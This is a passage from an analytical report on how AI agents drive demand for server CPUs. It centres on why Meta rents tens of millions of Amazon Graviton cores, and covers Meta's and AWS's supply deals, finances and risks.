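Even if agents are driving many of the CPU orders, the need may not last, because a tool can run for a long time while doing little computing. In laboratory measurements, coding agents used less than a quarter of one core on average, because their sandboxes spent so much time waiting. A company that reserves one or two whole cores for each agent is therefore buying several times what the agent uses. If large operators adopted packing software like TideSand, they could run many more agents on the CPUs they already own. They have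 good reason to do so now, because new chips are expensive and slow to arrive.

This argument is strong for coding agents but weaker for agents that search large document collections, because those agents keep their cores busy. Memory also limits how many sandboxes fit on a server. And a company can't always plan around the average, because it needs enough cores for the busiest hour.

If tasks become cheaper, people may run more of them, so total demand for CPUs may rise anyway. If better software cut the CPU and memory each task needs to a quarter, the number of tasks would have to quadruple before an operator needed as many cores as before. TideSand's developers calculated that CPU and memory make up 16% of the cost of running agents with an expensive model and 74% with a cheap one. The saving would therefore lower the total cost of a task by 12% in the first case and by about 55% in the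 second. A 12% cut is very unlikely to quadruple the number of tasks, and a 55% cut could do so only if users responded very strongly to price.

The reply works better for models than for CPUs. As models become cheaper and more capable, people give agents more work, and each new task needs some CPU time, whose price has hardly fallen. This extra work could outweigh any savings from packing, which is happening at the same time. Operators can make those savings only a few times, whereas the use of agents could keep growing for years, so CPU demand from agents seems more likely to rise than to fall. But it could easily rise much more slowly than AMD and Intel forecast.

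### How much of the demand comes from agents?

AMD divides the market into ordinary servers, host CPUs for accelerators, and CPUs for agents. Hu expected CPUs for agents to make up more than half of the market in the long term. In August, Su said that segment was the fastest-growing but still the smallest of the three. Her admission is especially useful because AMD benefits from making the segment sound large.

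Estimates from Intel and Hu give a rough upper limit on agents' share of the market. Intel's estimate of $40 billion presumably refers to the market in 2026. Hu put the market for ordinary servers at $25 billion to $30 billion in 2025 and described its growth as steady. If ordinary servers still account for at least $25 billion, the other two segments total at most $15 billion. Agents are the smaller of these, so they account for at most $7.5 billion, or 19% of the market.

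Another estimate starts from AMD's growth forecast of November 2025, before the surge, which implies a market of about $26 billion in 2025 and $31 billion in 2026. The actual market was about $9 billion larger than expected. If prices rose by 11% to 15%, as Omdia predicted, higher prices account for $4 billion to $5 billion of the difference. The remaining $4 billion to $5 billion includes spending on agents, extra host CPUs and early orders, so the agents' part might be only $3 billion.

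The figures come from different companies, which may define the market differently, but they are fairly consistent. A 30% rise in the number of chips and a 13% rise in price would have increased a $26 billion market to about $38 billion, close to Intel's figure of $40 billion. On these estimates, agents accounted for $3 billion to $7.5 billion of spending in 2026, which is 8% to 19% of the market and roughly a fifth to a half of its growth of about $14 billion.

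The true share could be higher for two reasons. AMD's original forecast may already have included some demand from agents. Also, the market estimates may leave out chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Graviton. Meta's agents could use millions of Graviton cores without adding to Intel's or AMD's sales.

Even a small share of demand can make a shortage much worse. According to Tunguz, Intel reported billions of dollars in unmet demand for its server CPUs. If agents added $3 billion to $7.5 billion of demand across the industry, removing that demand might have closed much of the gap. Fixing Intel's yields or giving CPUs more of TSMC's capacity might have done the same, so agents were probably necessary for a shortage this severe but not enough to cause it alone.

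## Why does Meta rent these processors from a competitor?

Meta probably rents Graviton because it wanted more CPUs than it could buy and house quickly enough. Price may explain why it chose Amazon's chip over other rented CPUs, but there is no good evidence that renting costs Meta less than owning. Meta already has millions of AMD CPUs, and AMD says its chips support Muse, Meta's main consumer agent. Amazon competes with Meta in advertising, shopping and AI, but Meta could move most of this work elsewhere without rewriting its software if it could find the chips.

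### Muse and its users

Meta uses the name Muse for both a family of language models and a consumer agent. It released the model Muse Spark in April 2026, followed in October by Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its first frontier model. *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026) reports that the agent can operate web pages, handle email and book trips. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and it asks for confirmation before sending an email or paying for something.

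The agent came out in September, although *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives August. September fits better with what Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October, as reported in *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (Global News, 2026). He said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million, use the agent every day. By July, more than a million businesses a week were also using Meta's agents to answer customers on WhatsApp and Messenger (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

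These numbers are small next to the Graviton order. If all 2.5 million daily users ran an agent at once, with two cores each, they would need 5 million cores, or 13% of the 38.4 million in the middle estimate. Permanently reserving two cores for each of the 10 million accounts would take 20 million, about half the order, but Meta has little reason to pay for cores that sit idle while users sleep. Meta signed the contract months before the agent came out, so it was ordering for the growth it hoped to see. Its apps have 3.64 billion daily users. If 100 million of them used Muse each day and one in five had an agent running at the busiest moment, those agents would need 40 million cores at two each.

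Zuckerberg said Meta hasn't launched Muse worldwide partly because it needs a lot of computing power. Meta plans to use capacity that is idle at quiet times, switch to more efficient models and improve inference. It expects to cut the computing cost per unit of service by more than 90% within a year. More efficient models and better inference mainly save accelerator time, so accelerator capacity is probably a bigger obstacle to a worldwide launch than CPU capacity, and more Graviton cores alone wouldn't remove that obstacle.

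Muse also runs at least partly on AMD's chips. According to *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026), AMD announced on 27 October that its EPYC processors support the dedicated computing environments behind the agent. "Dedicated" suggests that each user or task has a separate sandbox, which would suit an agent that handles private email. AMD was also announcing an investment in Meta, so it had good reason to emphasize its own role. But its claim is specific, and neither Meta nor Amazon has made a similar one about Graviton. Muse may use both chips, or Meta may keep Graviton mostly for other work, such as its programmers' agents or training.

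### What Meta already has

*AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) also reports that Meta has installed millions of AMD's EPYC processors over several generations. If "millions" means two million chips averaging 64 cores each, Meta has 128 million AMD cores, more than three times the middle estimate for Graviton. The 64-core average is a guess, since older chips have fewer cores than newer ones. Still, Graviton looks like a large addition to a supply that Meta mostly owns.

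Meta also plans to install more CPUs from other companies. In July, it was testing AMD's newest generation, Venice, in its laboratories and preparing to install it on a large scale, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026). Meta plans to use the following generation, Verano, as well. Nvidia's February agreement with Meta included its Grace and Vera CPUs, and in October NVIDIA (2026) wrote that Meta "intends" to install more Vera CPUs for agents. Meta was also one of the first large customers for Arm's own CPU, according to Network World.

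The table lists Meta's main supply agreements. The dollar amounts for Nvidia, AMD's accelerators and CoreWeave come from The Next Web, and the companies may define them differently.

| Supplier | What Meta gets | Announced size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | EPYC CPUs | Millions of chips | Already installed |
| AMD | Accelerators | Up to 6 gigawatts, about $60 billion | A ceiling; Meta was testing the first racks in October |
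| Nvidia | Accelerators and CPUs | Millions of chips, about $50 billion | Firm share unknown; the October expansion is an intention |
| Arm | CPUs | No amount | Unknown |
| Broadcom | Help with MTIA, Meta's own accelerators | More than 1 gigawatt at first, with a contract to 2029 | Firm share unknown |
| CoreWeave | Rented AI capacity | $35 billion, to December 2032 | Reported as a commitment |
| Nebius | Rented AI capacity | Up to $27 billion over five years | $12 billion dedicated to Meta, the rest conditional |
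| AWS | Rented Graviton CPUs | "Billions of dollars" over at least three years | Guaranteed minimum unknown |

Meta also agreed to buy AI chips from Google in early 2026, according to *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (Deutscher, 2026), which gives no separate amount for Google.

Adding up the announced amounts would overstate what Meta has to pay. The Next Web puts the total above $200 billion, although the amounts it lists come to $172 billion and it gives none for Broadcom or Amazon. Some of the amounts are also maximums, most clearly in the Nebius contract. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Nebius will supply $12 billion of dedicated capacity from early 2027. Meta also agreed to buy up to $15 billion of capacity that Nebius is building for other customers.

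That second part closely matches an item in Meta's accounts. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's first-quarter report, lists an obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years. Meta doesn't name the provider, but it is very likely Nebius. The obligation shrinks if the provider sells the capacity to someone else, so Meta could end up paying little or nothing for it.

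### Speed and scarcity

The Next Web argues that Meta is renting because building the same capacity would take longer than its plans for agents allow. It cites no one at Meta for this, but the amount of power involved makes the explanation plausible. Meta is building four computing clusters of more than a gigawatt each, and the servers for 38.4 million cores could take almost a fifth of a gigawatt. Renting puts the CPUs on Amazon's power supply and leaves more of Meta's own power for accelerators, which are harder to place in someone else's building at short notice.

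But Graviton5 was still in preview in April, while AMD's competing Turin chips were already on sale. If Meta could have bought all the Turin chips it wanted and had somewhere to put them, renting Graviton would have saved little time.

Meta probably couldn't buy enough server CPUs elsewhere, because they were scarce. Amazon orders Graviton directly from TSMC, so the contract gives Meta access to manufacturing capacity that Amazon has reserved, in addition to what AMD and Nvidia can supply. The deal doesn't increase the industry's total supply, since the cores Meta rents are unavailable to other AWS customers.

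Graviton was also in short supply. According to The Next Web, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in his April letter to shareholders that two large customers had asked to buy all of the Graviton capacity for 2026 and that Amazon had refused. The article doesn't name the customers, and Meta could have been one of them. A buyer who knew that others wanted the whole supply had a good reason to sign a long contract early.

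Scarcity and speed are hard to separate, because a shortage mostly means a longer wait for processors. Together they best explain why Meta rents processors as well as buying them. They are consistent with the timing, the size of the order and Meta's continued purchases of every other CPU it can get.

### Was Graviton cheaper?

Bshara's explanation was price performance, and Meta gave a similar one. In Meta's post, Santosh Janardhan said that Graviton lets the company run this work "with the performance and efficiency we need at our scale". Analyst Matt Kimball told Network World that the chip's role at Meta is general-purpose computing optimised for cost and efficiency.

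It is unclear from the statements what Graviton was cheaper than. It could plausibly have been cheaper than other rented CPUs, because Amazon doesn't have to pay AMD or Intel a profit on the chip. It would be harder for Graviton to be cheaper than servers Meta owns, because a renter also pays Amazon's profit on the whole service. To use invented figures, suppose a server costs $30,000 to build, house and run for three years, before anyone's profit, and AMD would add $5,000 for its chip. Meta would pay $35,000 to own the AMD server, so renting would be cheaper only if Amazon added less than $5,000, or about 17% of its costs. Whether renting was actually cheaper than owning depends on a discount that neither company has disclosed.

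Meta's other purchases suggest that renting isn't much cheaper. If Meta could save a lot by renting Graviton, it would have less reason to install Venice, plan for Verano and buy more Vera CPUs. Meta ran a small amount of Graviton before April, so its engineers could measure the chip on their own programs, which lends some support to Bshara's claim. Graviton was most likely good value compared with other capacity Meta could get at the time.

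Renting can also be cheaper if the need is temporary. A customer who wants extra cores for three years doesn't have to find a use for them in the fourth, and Amazon takes the loss if newer chips make Graviton5 unattractive by then. Meta would value this flexibility more if it were unsure how many CPUs its agents will need, and such doubt would be reasonable because better software could reduce the number considerably.

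### Does it spread the risk?

Meta says it wants several sources of computing. This protects it against some problems. If one chip has a design flaw or arrives late, Meta can shift work to the others. Having alternatives also helps in negotiations, because AMD knows Meta can take a large order elsewhere.

The protection is much weaker against trouble in manufacturing, because Meta has diversified its manufacturers far less than its chip designers, landlords and cloud providers. TSMC makes Graviton5, AMD's server chips, Nvidia's Vera and Arm's CPU, so an earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island would affect all four. Intel has its own factories and would be the obvious way to spread that risk, but none of the large agreements that Meta announced in 2026 is with Intel. Intel's own factory problems may be the reason.

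Meta's relationships with AMD and Nvidia carry another risk. Its February agreement with AMD lets Meta acquire about 10% of AMD if the companies meet certain targets, and AMD and Nvidia are now buying shares in Meta. These ties give the companies reasons to support each other, but also mean that a fall in demand for AI would hurt all three at once. The Graviton contract involves no reported exchange of shares.

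### Paying over time

Renting changes when Meta pays and how the cost appears in its accounts. When Meta buys a server, the payment is capital expenditure and immediately reduces free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capital expenditure. The server becomes an asset, and Meta deducts its cost from profit gradually over its working life, a process called depreciation.

A cloud contract is normally a service, so Meta pays for capacity as it uses it, records the payments as operating expenses, and adds no servers to its assets. In its 2025 results, Meta (2026) listed spending on outside clouds, along with depreciation, among the infrastructure costs that would raise its expenses. The payments still reduce free cash flow, but over several years.

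In a hypothetical example, Meta could buy servers for $6 billion and use them for five years, or rent the same capacity for $3 billion a year for three years. The purchase price excludes electricity and other running costs, which the rent would cover.

| | Buying | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid in the first year | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Capital expenditure in the first year | $6 billion | None |
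| Charge against profit in the first year | $1.2 billion | $3 billion |
| Cash paid over three years | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| Value of the servers in the accounts after three years | $2.4 billion | None |

In the first year, renting leaves Meta with $3 billion more cash but $1.8 billion less profit. That suits a company with healthy profits and little spare cash, which fairly describes Meta in the second half of 2026.

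If the contract gives Meta control of particular machines, Meta may have to account for it differently, as a lease, which would put an asset and a debt-like obligation on its balance sheet. This could apply if whole servers are reserved for one customer. Meta's capital expenditure figure already includes some lease payments, according to its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Neither company has said how it accounts for the Graviton deal.

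### How short of cash is Meta?

Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in all of 2026. In the second quarter, its operations brought in $31.9 billion, and $31.1 billion of that went to capital expenditure, Fortune (2026) reported. Free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter.

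Its future obligations have grown even faster. The first column of figures below covers leases Meta has signed but that haven't started, mostly for data centres. The second covers contracts it can't cancel, including those for cloud capacity, servers and electricity. The June figures come from BTW Media and the September ones from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026).

| End of | Leases not yet started | Contracts Meta can't cancel |
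|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $183 billion | $238 billion |
| June 2026 | $279 billion | $349 billion |
| September 2026 | $356 billion | $455 billion |

The total almost doubled in six months, to about $810 billion. Meta has to pay about $121 billion under these agreements in 2027 alone, although the total isn't debt and some of the leases start as late as 2036. Most of the $455 billion relates to AI infrastructure, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). A Graviton contract worth $5 billion to $15 billion would be only 1% to 3% of that $455 billion.

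According to Meta's first-quarter report, the company signed additional multiyear infrastructure contracts in April 2026, which raised the commitments it can't cancel by about $24 billion. If the Graviton deal was one of them, its guaranteed minimum can't be more than $24 billion and is presumably well below that, because the total covers more than one contract. At AWS's published three-year price, 38.4 million cores would cost $22 billion, which would leave only $2 billion for the other contracts. This is further evidence that Meta got a discount or guaranteed only part of the spending. The limit doesn't apply if Meta signed the Graviton deal before April, and the deal could be worth more than its minimum.

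On 26 October, Meta announced a plan to sell up to $95 billion of shares, mainly to pay for data centres and computing. It would raise $35 billion at once, partly through preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones, and up to $60 billion through gradual sales that it expects to begin in early 2027. The next day it increased the immediate sale to $37.5 billion, bringing the maximum total to $97.5 billion. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that investors asked for about five times as many ordinary shares as Meta was offering.

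Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of the shares and AMD $1 billion. Broadcom is probably buying another $1 billion, since *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the three suppliers are investing a total of $5 billion. Some of that money will return to them when Meta buys their products. But the $5 billion is small compared with either the share sale or Meta's orders, so those orders can't depend on it.

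Paying for CPUs over several years helps a company raising this much money, but it was probably a side benefit of the April deal, not the reason for it. In the example above, renting saves $3 billion in the first year, about 2% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026, so Meta could have bought the servers by spending slightly less on something else. Its cash position was also better in April than in October. Paying later would matter more if Meta were deciding today.

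### Renting and selling at the same time

On 1 July, less than ten weeks after the Graviton announcement, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta planned to sell computing capacity it didn't need. Meta was still deciding whether to rent out the hardware or sell access to AI models running on it. Meta's shares rose by 8.8% that day. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent capacity to Meta and would compete with it under the plan, fell by 13.9% and 17%.

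Two weeks later, the New York Times reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in talks to lease data centre capacity from Meta. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) gives the reported terms as $10 billion over two years, with Anthropic able to cancel early. Anthropic had proposed the idea in June, and the talks were at an early stage.

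Meta could easily have had too many accelerators for a few months and too few CPUs, which would explain most of the apparent contradiction in renting tens of millions of cores while having computing to spare. The July reports were about AI infrastructure, which mainly means accelerators, and Anthropic would most likely have wanted Meta's Nvidia servers because its software already runs on them. Spare GPUs can't run a web browser or a test suite for an agent. The GPU servers also contain CPUs, but when a customer rents a server, its CPUs are busy supplying data to the GPUs.

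Timing may explain the rest. Data centres add capacity in large blocks, while use of a new product grows gradually or in hard-to-predict jumps. Muse hadn't launched in July. A two-year lease to Anthropic would have earned Meta money from accelerators it expected to need later, although an option to leave early would have made that income less certain.

The October results are harder to reconcile with a surplus, because Zuckerberg said then that Muse's computing needs were holding back its worldwide launch. Meta may have used up the spare capacity by the autumn, or it may have been planning to sell capacity it hadn't yet built. A customer like Anthropic might also pay more for an hour of GPU time than Meta could earn by using it for a new agent that is still building its user base.

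Neither plan appears to have led to an announced deal by early December. Zuckerberg hinted at a cloud business during the July results, according to Fortune's headline, but Meta doesn't seem to have opened a general service for renting out its hardware. In October, Meta said it would use the new clusters for training, recommendations, advertising and new products, and didn't mention outside customers. Meta and Anthropic haven't announced a lease either. Meta did go ahead in July with plans to sell developers access to Muse Spark 1.1, a model for programming. That is a smaller step because Meta keeps control of the hardware and can limit how much of it customers use.

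In April, Kimball doubted that Meta wanted to become a general cloud provider, and so far that doubt looks justified. Kimball expected Meta to offer some of its capacity through its own AI services instead.

### What dependence on Amazon costs

Renting from a competitor is risky because Amazon could raise the price or refuse to renew the contract once Meta depends on its processors. Meta would then have to replace the equivalent of 200,000 Graviton5 chips, or about 150,000 of AMD's 256-core Venice chips, and find up to 195 megawatts to power them. That would be very difficult during a shortage. But a three-year contract that began in 2026 would run until 2029, and the shortage may have eased by then.

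The software would be easier to move than the hardware. Nvidia's Vera and Arm's CPU use the same family of instructions as Graviton, so programs that Meta has rebuilt for Graviton should run on them after testing. Many cloud customers come to depend on databases and other services that only their provider offers. Meta would avoid much of that dependence if it rented bare-metal instances, which are plain servers, and ran its own software on them.

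Amazon will also learn how many cores Meta uses, when it uses them and how quickly it wants more, although AWS's security design should keep Amazon from reading Meta's data. This information would be useful to Amazon because it has its own AI assistant. It is probably a minor drawback for Meta, which already tells investors a good deal about its growth every quarter.

To run the same work on both AMD's CPUs and Graviton, Meta has to build and test each program separately for each chip, and may need to tune it as well. A sandbox that Meta pauses on an AMD server can't simply resume on a Graviton one. This reduces the benefit of a large pool of cores, because spare capacity of one kind can't always relieve a shortage of the other. Moving a model from Nvidia's accelerators to AMD's or Meta's own takes much more work than moving a program between CPUs. For CPUs, a company of Meta's size can spread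 the engineering cost over tens of millions of cores.

The distance between Meta's and AWS's data centres would add little to the time an agent takes. If the model ran in Meta's building and the tools ran in an AWS data centre, with a delay of 50 milliseconds each way, a task with 30 turns would lose three seconds. The turns themselves would take about four minutes at the typical pace of 8.3 seconds each. Agents that search Meta's own posts or product listings are a poorer fit, since Meta would have to copy the data to AWS or send many requests back to its own buildings. Coding sandboxes and web browsing need little of Meta's data, so they are the easiest work to move to a competitor's machines.

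## What does Amazon gain?

Amazon gains a large, long-term customer for its own processor, on which Intel and AMD earn no profit. If the contract is worth $5 billion to $15 billion over three years, it adds only about 1% to 3% to AWS's sales, but that amount is equal to 7% to 20% of the Amazon chip business's revenue. Amazon already had more demand for Graviton than it could meet, so part of the gain is Meta's promise to pay for years. But Amazon has to spend billions of dollars before Meta's payments cover the cost, when it is already spending more cash than it brings in.

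### From Annapurna Labs to Graviton5

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs in 2015, according to The Next Web, and the unit now designs Graviton, Trainium and the Nitro hardware inside AWS servers. The first Graviton came out in 2018. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a letter to shareholders published in April 2026 that virtually all CPU work ran on Intel chips before Graviton. He added that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers, now use Graviton.

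That percentage counts customers, so it is a poor measure of how much they use the chip. A better measure is Graviton's share of the processors AWS installs. At its annual conference in December 2024, AWS said that more than half of the CPU capacity it had added in the previous two years was Graviton. Many older servers still run on Intel and AMD chips, and AWS continues to buy these chips for customers whose software needs them.

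### Who gets the saving?

Amazon saves money by buying Graviton chips directly from TSMC, because the price doesn't include a CPU vendor's profit. It still has to pay its own engineers and pay Arm for the core designs.

Designing its own chips saves Amazon money only if it makes a lot of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that TSMC charges $3,000 to make a chip that AMD would sell for $8,000. Amazon saves $5,000 per chip before design costs. If designing one generation costs $500 million, making 100,000 chips adds $5,000 to the cost of each, which cancels the saving. Making a million adds only $500 to each. Another 200,000 chips for Meta would add almost nothing to the design cost, so Amazon would save about $1 billion on them, which it could split between a lower price for Meta and a higher profit for itself.

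Amazon says it passes much of the saving on to customers. In October, Jassy said Graviton's price performance was 30% to 40% better than that of the alternatives, according to 鲍. A customer would then pay 23% to 29% less for the same work. But AWS also sets the prices of its Intel and AMD servers, so if Jassy was comparing Graviton with those, the gap partly reflects Amazon's own pricing. Jassy also said that customers had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using Amazon's chips, including Trainium.

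Amazon's share of the saving is harder to see. In MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Jassy predicted that Trainium would raise operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, by several percentage points compared with using other companies' chips for inference. He gave no such figure for Graviton. AWS kept 39% of its third-quarter sales as operating profit. At that margin, a $10 billion contract would produce $3.9 billion in operating profit over three years, or $1.3 billion a year, while AWS earned $17.8 billion in the third quarter alone. The contract's margin would be lower if Meta received a large discount, though Amazon would save money by not paying an outside chip vendor's profit.

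The servers should also outlast the contract's minimum term. Amazon expects chips and servers to last five or six years, so it may need another customer for the last two or three. Recent demand for old chips is encouraging. Jassy said that unfilled orders for earlier generations of Graviton had doubled in one quarter after Graviton5 came out. But that happened during a shortage, and Amazon may find it harder to rent out old processors in 2029, when a three-year contract that began in 2026 would end.

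### Jassy's letter

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the letter on 9 April, fifteen days before the Meta announcement. In the letter, Jassy wrote that Amazon's chip business had passed an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $20 billion and was more than doubling each year. That figure covered Graviton, Trainium and Nitro, and the revenue came through EC2 because Amazon didn't sell the chips themselves.

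The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the sales of a company like Intel, whose data centre revenue in the first quarter was also equivalent to about $20 billion a year. Rent for a server covers its memory, electricity and building as well as the processor. Amazon may count all of that rent or only part of it. Customers don't rent Nitro hardware separately, so Amazon presumably assigns some of the rent to it, but it hasn't published the method.

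Jassy also wrote that the run rate would be about $50 billion if the business stood alone and sold the chips made that year to AWS and other companies. Much of the difference comes from timing. A chip sold for $10,000 adds that amount to revenue at once, while a chip rented out for $2,000 a year takes five years to bring in the same total. The $50 billion also depends on the price that AWS, by far the largest buyer, would pay. The figure is a reasonable way to compare Amazon's production with other chip companies', but Amazon doesn't receive that revenue.

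The business is growing quickly on any definition. Jassy told analysts that it had grown by nearly 40% in the first quarter, which implies a run rate of about $14 billion or $15 billion at the end of 2025. Amazon's results for that period gave a run rate of more than $10 billion, but only for Trainium and Graviton. The wider definition includes Nitro, which probably explains most of the gap, so comparing the $10 billion with the later $20 billion exaggerates the growth. Amazon said the figure had passed $25 billion by the second quarter. None of these statements gives Graviton's revenue separately.

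Jassy said Amazon had refused two companies' requests for all of its 2026 Graviton capacity because other customers needed it. Amazon has not identified the companies, and neither SiliconANGLE nor The Next Web (2026) named them in reporting on the letter. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are equally plausible candidates, since all three are AI developers with very large AWS contracts. If Meta was one of the two, it may have settled for tens of millions of cores two weeks after the letter.

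The requests are good evidence that Graviton was scarce, but weaker evidence of how much customers would have bought. Asking didn't commit them to buying anything, and Jassy described the requests while defending a plan to spend about $200 billion in a year. Still, if other companies wanted the same processors, Amazon didn't need Meta to fill its servers in 2026. The agreement with Meta added a promise lasting until at least 2029.

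### CPUs in other AI companies' contracts

OpenAI had discussed CPUs with AWS in such numbers before Meta did. The seven-year, $38 billion agreement that OpenAI and AWS announced in November 2025 was mainly for Nvidia GPUs, but it also let OpenAI expand to tens of millions of CPUs for agents. The companies presumably meant cores or virtual CPUs, because tens of millions of whole chips would be an enormous order. They didn't promise that OpenAI would use the CPUs or say that they would be Gravitons. The technology newsletter Stratechery called the agreement fairly small for OpenAI, which had a $300 billion deal with Oracle and a $250 billion one with Microsoft (Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*).

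OpenAI committed in February 2026 to spend $100 billion on AWS over eight years. Anthropic followed in April. Under the terms in its IPO prospectus, it must spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). In its first-quarter results, Amazon described both deals in terms of Trainium.

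| Customer | Commitment | Average per year | Chips mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years | $5.4 billion | Nvidia GPUs, with an option for tens of millions of CPUs |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $100 billion over eight years | $12.5 billion | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium from 2027 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | At least $110 billion over ten years | $11 billion | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium |
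| Meta, April 2026 | Estimated at $5–15 billion over three years | $1.7–5 billion | Tens of millions of Graviton cores |

Both Trainium customers will also need many CPUs, to host their accelerators and to run sandboxes for the coding agents they train and operate. Their commitments could include a good deal of Graviton, but the amounts in Amazon's summaries are for accelerators. Meta's contract is unusual because it is mainly for CPUs, which makes it valuable to Amazon as an advertisement. Jassy used it on the April earnings call as the leading example of agents' demand for CPUs.

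The more than twentyfold rise in revenue commitments that Amazon reported in October applied to Graviton and Trainium separately, according to the machine-assisted Chinese transcript that 鲍 published, so Trainium did not account for all of the growth. But Graviton may have started from a very low base, because many customers rent CPUs by the hour or commit to general spending not tied to one chip. If Graviton commitments stood at $500 million in the autumn of 2025, a $10 billion contract with Meta would have raised them to 21 times that amount. The increase could therefore have come mostly from one customer, and it doesn't mean use of the chip grew twentyfold.

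### Paying for the servers first

Jassy wrote in April that Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers. When Amazon is growing fast, these payments can exceed the cash coming in, even if every project eventually makes money.

That was happening by the third quarter of 2026. AWS sales rose 39.3% from a year earlier, and its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, according to Amazon. The whole company's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September, but its free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion, from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Capital expenditure in the quarter was $75.9 billion, up from $34.2 billion a year earlier, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) for the earlier figure.

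D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and that its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, partly because investors worried about the cash it was using. Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to Millward (2026) in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*.

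At an assumed $30,000 each, 200,000 servers for Meta would cost Amazon $6 billion, less than 3% of its capital expenditure for 2026. If Meta paid $10 billion evenly over three years, Amazon would recover the $6 billion after about 22 months, before counting electricity and other running costs. Amazon provides the money that Meta avoids spending in the first year.

The order is even smaller when measured by electricity use. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, and Meta's cores would need 2% to 5% of that. Getting enough processors is probably harder for Amazon than finding somewhere to put them.

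### Selling chips outside AWS

Amazon could also sell its chips to companies that run them in their own data centres. Jassy wrote in his letter that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of them. On the April call, he discussed the idea only for Trainium and said Amazon would have to decide how many chips to keep for existing cloud customers. Amazon was still evaluating the plan in July, according to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October, Jassy said outside sales of Trainium would begin at the end of 2027.

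Amazon has announced no such plan for Graviton. The suggestion comes from Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who argue in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon has a strong case for selling both chips, because it could undercut the large markups that competing chip companies charge. They also point to a reorganisation in December 2025 that moved Annapurna out of AWS into a separate group under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy. Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account, which gives its managers more reason to look for customers beyond AWS.

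Selling Graviton chips would bring in cash at once, and the buyer would pay for the memory, building and power. That would suit Amazon, whose free cash flow is negative. But Amazon would give up years of rent. Under a $10 billion contract, each of Meta's 200,000 servers would bring in $50,000 over three years. A CPU alone is likely to sell for far less, although much of the $50,000 would go on the rest of the server and its running costs. Each chip sold would also leave AWS with one fewer to rent out, so while customers are asking for the whole supply, outside sales make sense only if Amazon can get more chips made.

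Meta would be an obvious buyer, since it has its own data centres and will already have prepared its software for the chip. It might then rent less from AWS.

### Too few chips, and a few very large customers

Amazon depends on TSMC for both of its main chips. Graviton5 and Trainium3 both use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so they may compete for the same production lines. Trainium had more than $225 billion of commitments by April, many times the likely value of Meta's contract, so Amazon could come under pressure to favour it if TSMC can't supply enough of both. In *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, Chen (2026) also links TSMC's capacity to the decision to sell Amazon's AI chips outside AWS.

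Memory is another possible cost. Jassy said in April that memory prices had "skyrocketed" but that Amazon had secured a significant supply early. By July, management had told analysts that new long-term contracts would reflect higher component prices. If Meta's April contract fixed the rent, Amazon bears any increase in the cost of servers it has yet to buy, each of which may need 768 GB of memory.

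AWS's reliance on a few customers is a bigger concern for the company as a whole. Its backlog, the value of contracted services it hasn't yet delivered, rose from $364 billion in March to $578 billion in September. The March figure excluded Anthropic's new commitment, which therefore accounts for about half of the increase. If the backlog includes the $110 billion from Anthropic and the $100 billion from OpenAI in full, those two contracts make up more than a third of it. Amazon has also invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, and its agreement with OpenAI came with a $50 billion investment. The Next Web argued in April that Amazon was in effect funding some of the demand it cites to justify its spending.

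Meta's contract slightly reduces this problem because Meta pays mainly from an established advertising business, and Amazon has not reported buying a stake in Meta. But Meta is still another very large customer whose spending depends on the success of AI.

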